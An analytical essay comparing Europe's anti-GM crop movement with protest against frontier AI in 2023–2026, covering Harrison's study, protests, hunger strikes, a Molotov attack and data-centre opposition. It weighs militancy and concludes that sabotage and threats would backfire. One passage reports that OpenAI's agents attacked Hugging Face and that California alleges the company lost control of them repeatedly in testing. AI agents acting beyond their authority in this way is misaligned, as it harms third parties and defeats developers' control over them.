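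### Harrison's findings

Harrison thought three conditions had helped the GM movement, and doubted that AI protesters had any of them in 2023.

Events outside the anti-GM movement's control had made people receptive to it. Harrison calls these "trigger events" and names BSE, the arrival of GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, none of which was evidence that GM food was dangerous. AI had produced no similar event, and even the release of ChatGPT had not clearly changed public sentiment. The anti-GM movement also had sympathetic politicians in several governments, whereas no governing party wanted to pause AI. Harrison considered this lack of political support the main obstacle.

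The third condition was decentralised rule-making, which had let strict governments lead the rest of the EU towards stricter rules. Harrison expected this to happen less with AI. The EU's AI Act leaves member states little room to set stricter rules for the most capable models, and a company that disliked Californian rules could move to Texas.

Harrison advised AI protesters to talk about injustice more than about the odds of extinction, and to ally with artists who were suing AI companies. Harrison advised against sabotaging chip production, expecting it to put off potential supporters and provoke a crackdown, because governments regard chips as strategically important. Sabotage also seemed unlikely to change the plans of companies that were not training models for short-term profit. Harrison was undecided about non-violent disruption, partly because it might alienate safety researchers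 inside AI companies, who were potential allies of a kind GM activists did not have at Monsanto.

One of Harrison's premises is that the destruction of field trials was a success, because the number of European trials fell. But the attacks probably account directly for only about a tenth of the fall.

One reader objected that the study had left out most plant scientists' view that Europe's GM rules are a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops. Another reader proposed counting how often protest movements had turned out to be right. Harrison doubted that GM activists belonged in the same category as AI protesters, many of whom are AI researchers, and suggested the atomic scientists who warned about nuclear weapons as a closer match. Both readers' points are reasons not to treat a movement's success as proof that it was right, though neither affects whether protest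 works.

### What has changed since 2023

Frontier AI companies are now far larger than Monsanto was in the late 1990s, when it was worth over $25 billion. In 2023 Harrison valued OpenAI at around $30 billion and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at around $5 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic went public in the largest share offering ever, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that the company was seeking to justify a valuation of a trillion dollars.

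Harrison also believed that the biotechnology industry had lobbied harder than AI companies were, and warned that this could change quickly. A television campaign suggests that it has. Crawford (2026), in a commentator's blog post titled *Data Centers Strike Back*, traces the campaign to a trade group whose board includes Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The campaign paid one Washington station $243,425 for 267 advertisements in three weeks. Monsanto spent far more on a European campaign in 1998, $5 million, but the $243,425 covers only one station.

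AI protesters have gained political allies too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to the magazine *Reason*. It has not become law. In the midterm elections that November, voters elected many Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres, according to the Associated Press article *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026).

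Some recent AI incidents could also serve as trigger events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California is suing OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026)). Unlike BSE, these events are direct evidence about the technology in dispute.

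### How the two cases differ

| | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | Open fields, usually at published locations | Guarded computing sites |
| Official permission | Needed before a trial or a sale | Not needed before training in the US or the EU |
| Benefit to the public | Little that shoppers noticed | More than a billion people use AI |
| Main buyers | Food sold through a few supermarket chains | Individuals, governments and businesses of every kind |
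| If developers move abroad | The EU can still refuse the crop | Users can often still reach the model online |
| Rivalry between states | A trade dispute | Competition for economic and military power |

Crop destruction had its clearest effect by raising the cost of research, which it could hardly do for AI. The €1.4 million that Swiss researchers spent on guarding GM wheat would add 0.14 percent to the price of a €1 billion data centre, and AI companies guard their sites anyway. Field trials are also easier to delay because they depend on the season, so an attack could set a researcher back a year.

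The rules on permission matter more. GM crops needed EU approval, so deadlock among governments kept them off the market, but AI development can usually continue during a deadlock. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can normally prevent a vote on a bill, which helps opponents of new restrictions. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict models or fine the companies that provide them, but companies do not need its consent to train them. China requires companies to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public, but its government wants to lead in AI, and independent groups have little freedom to campaign against its decisions.

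Shoppers could give up GM food without noticing, whereas AI users would lose something by giving up AI. Harrison points out, though, that a pause in training new models would leave people with the ones they already have. Harrison also cites a YouGov poll in which people who used AI more were more worried about it.

AI also has no obvious counterpart to the supermarkets. Harrison considered a boycott unworkable because AI companies sell to so many kinds of customer. The companies' employees may have more influence. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and within months the company said it would not renew the contract.

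Seed companies that moved research to America still needed the EU's approval to sell to European farmers, whereas an AI company can train a model in one country and serve customers in another over the internet. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software for evading such blocks rose by 400 percent, according to Harrison. But frontier models depend on advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, so Harrison thought the United States could impose a temporary pause by itself.

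Rivalry between states makes restraint harder, because a government that slows its own AI companies may fear helping a competitor. The worst that Europe risked over GM crops was losing a trade case. Harrison argues that such rivalry isn't decisive, and estimates that protest raised the probability of President Reagan's turn towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s by 20 to 40 percentage points. But that turn led to treaties that bound both sides, whereas the EU restricted GM crops on its own.

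### Protest against AI in 2025 and 2026

The two best-known protest groups disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, uses petitions, lobbying and legal demonstrations. Two former participants started Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister organisation, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), "I kicked them out." Both groups say they are committed to non-violence.

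In 2025 Stop AI's members protested repeatedly at OpenAI, and one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. That November the other founder allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. It also told them to remove their badges when leaving the building, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Stop AI removed the founder, who had disappeared and was still missing the following April.

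On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and details of his mental health emerged in court (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

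He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years. The group condemned the attack and banned him. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he never had a role in the group's work, and that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when the answer was yes.

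Most AI protests have been peaceful, and many have been legal. In July 2026, hundreds of people marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). In October, a nationwide protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for new laws from Congress (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026).

Other protesters broke the law without hurting anyone. In August, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters and police arrested four for blocking the doors. An officer told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. In September, vandals also ransacked an AI laboratory (Wilkins 2026,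 *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

Four days after the arrests at Anthropic, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists demands that include an end to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. Callender also wanted Anthropic to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Meeting any one of the eight conditions would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Unlike the French hunger strikers of 2008, Callender was asking for things that nobody had promised. The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December, when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

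The companies have mostly answered by defending debate and condemning violence. After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the broadcaster KRDO that society needed "a robust debating of ideas". The companies may also be watching their critics more closely. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was developing a system to track activism against AI.

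### Opposition to data centres

People who live near proposed data centres have become a separate and probably larger source of opposition. Many care more about electricity, water and land than about superintelligence, much as French farmers opposed GM crops because of patents and corporate power. In November 2026 groups planned protests in 15 European countries. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) found that the groups were strikingly diverse but agreed on one demand, a moratorium on new large data centres.

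Much of this opposition takes place at public meetings and in planning disputes. American police had arrested at least 37 data-centre protesters in 2026 by early August, most of them peaceful and accused of breaking petty rules, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026). But some local officials have received threats, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026).

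In the largest illegal action, protesters occupied a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam on 6 November. Some clashed with police, who detained 150 to 200 people. Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone unlawful acts. In Finland, environmental reviews and a halt to work followed reports that 400,000 trees had been felled for Google data centres (Walsh (2026), in *Google data centers face backlash over Finland forest clearances*). Official procedures can therefore stop building work, at least for a time, without an occupation.

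It is less certain that fewer European data centres would slow frontier AI. Companies can build elsewhere, just as seed companies moved their trials, and many data centres do not train frontier models.

### Delays and public opinion

AI companies themselves announced the most concrete delays of 2026. In September OpenAI shelved a model planned for release in October after it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

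Amodei announced the delay on the eighth day of the hunger strike outside the building, but said that no incident had prompted the decision. As with the seed companies, neither the timing nor the stated reason settles what caused it. The delay also seems to have had little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

Concern among researchers is another source of pressure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of rushing recklessly towards self-improving models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Some industry leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, according to the same article. Coxon later joined the protest of 19 November, where David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke.

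The public was already fairly sympathetic to a pause in 2023. Harrison cites YouGov polls in which 69 percent of American adults in April and 61 percent in July supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. A poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, with slightly different wording, found 51 percent support. But fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, so much of this support may have been shallow.

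More recent figures measure worry, not support for a pause. Krištopaitytė reports that 52 percent of Americans worry about AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most are pessimistic about its effects. Their concerns are generally about jobs and human relationships, not extinction. A group that wants to stop superintelligence can therefore count on broad unease but not on broad agreement with its argument. The French polls on GM crops also showed that support for a movement's aim does not imply support for illegal tactics.

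### The arguments for and against militancy

The case for militancy is that small groups can matter when a decision is close, as it was over the 1999 moratorium. AI protesters are few, but a blockade brings attention that a petition may not. The news agency AFP covered the demonstration at Anthropic for an international audience in *'We don’t want to die'* (2026), although it put the crowd at only about a hundred. Experiments also suggest that a radical group can make a moderate one more acceptable, so PauseAI might look more reasonable to a legislator who has just heard about Stop AI.

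This argument is strongest for open, non-violent disobedience by people who accept arrest, and it gives little support to sabotage. The experiments found that property destruction could help moderates, but the public has to be able to tell the moderates from the people destroying property. After the attack on Altman's home, people confused PauseAI with Stop AI and asked both about a man who had belonged to neither. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI in general.

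Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk could radicalise anxious young people even without any call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together groups that want regulation and people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring the groups' concerns could feed extremism. The two disagree about who is responsible, but the attack forced peaceful campaigners to spend time answering for it. Elmore was on the way to meetings with members of Congress when the questions began.

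The main argument against militancy is that it harms people. Attacks on GM crops frightened farmers' families, and one farmer responded with a gun. Threats against AI companies have already led to a lockdown, and the attack in April hit the home where Altman lived with his husband and small child. An angry fringe is harder to control when its members believe everyone's life is at stake.

Militancy could also drive away the movement's allies among researchers. French activists against GM crops had few scientific allies to lose. AI protesters depend on people like Coxon and Krueger to make their warnings credible, and on sympathetic employees who might object from inside. Those people are unlikely to ally with anyone who threatens their colleagues. If threats made AI research more secretive and more expensive to protect, universities and independent safety groups would probably suffer most,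 as some public institutes did when activists destroyed GM trials.

For AI, the case against sabotage and threats is much stronger than the case for them. They could not raise costs enough to matter, and they would endanger people and alienate the researchers the movement needs most. The evidence on peaceful disobedience is more balanced.

### What might carry over

The GM case offers more guidance on lawful pressure, although each lesson depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

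If a law required companies to get official approval before training or releasing the largest AI models, opponents could slow those companies down without a majority, by concentrating on the few governments or officials whose consent was necessary. GM opponents had such a law from the start, but AI campaigners would first need a majority to pass one. Until then, the nearest equivalent is planning permission for data centres, which is decided by local councils whose main concern is seldom frontier AI.

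A court case can extend strict rules that already exist, as the Confédération paysanne's lawsuit did for gene-edited plants. Governments may respond with a looser law, though. California's case against OpenAI could likewise limit how companies test their agents, or lead the industry to lobby for protection.

Pressure on buyers could work if a few of them came to matter as much to AI companies as supermarkets did to food producers. Governments are the most plausible candidates because they buy on a large scale and can set safety conditions in their contracts. Investors may have similar influence now that Anthropic has shareholders to answer to, though so far they have mostly rewarded growth.

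If another serious incident occurs, groups that already have proposals and allies in government will be better able to use it, as GM opponents in several countries were after BSE.
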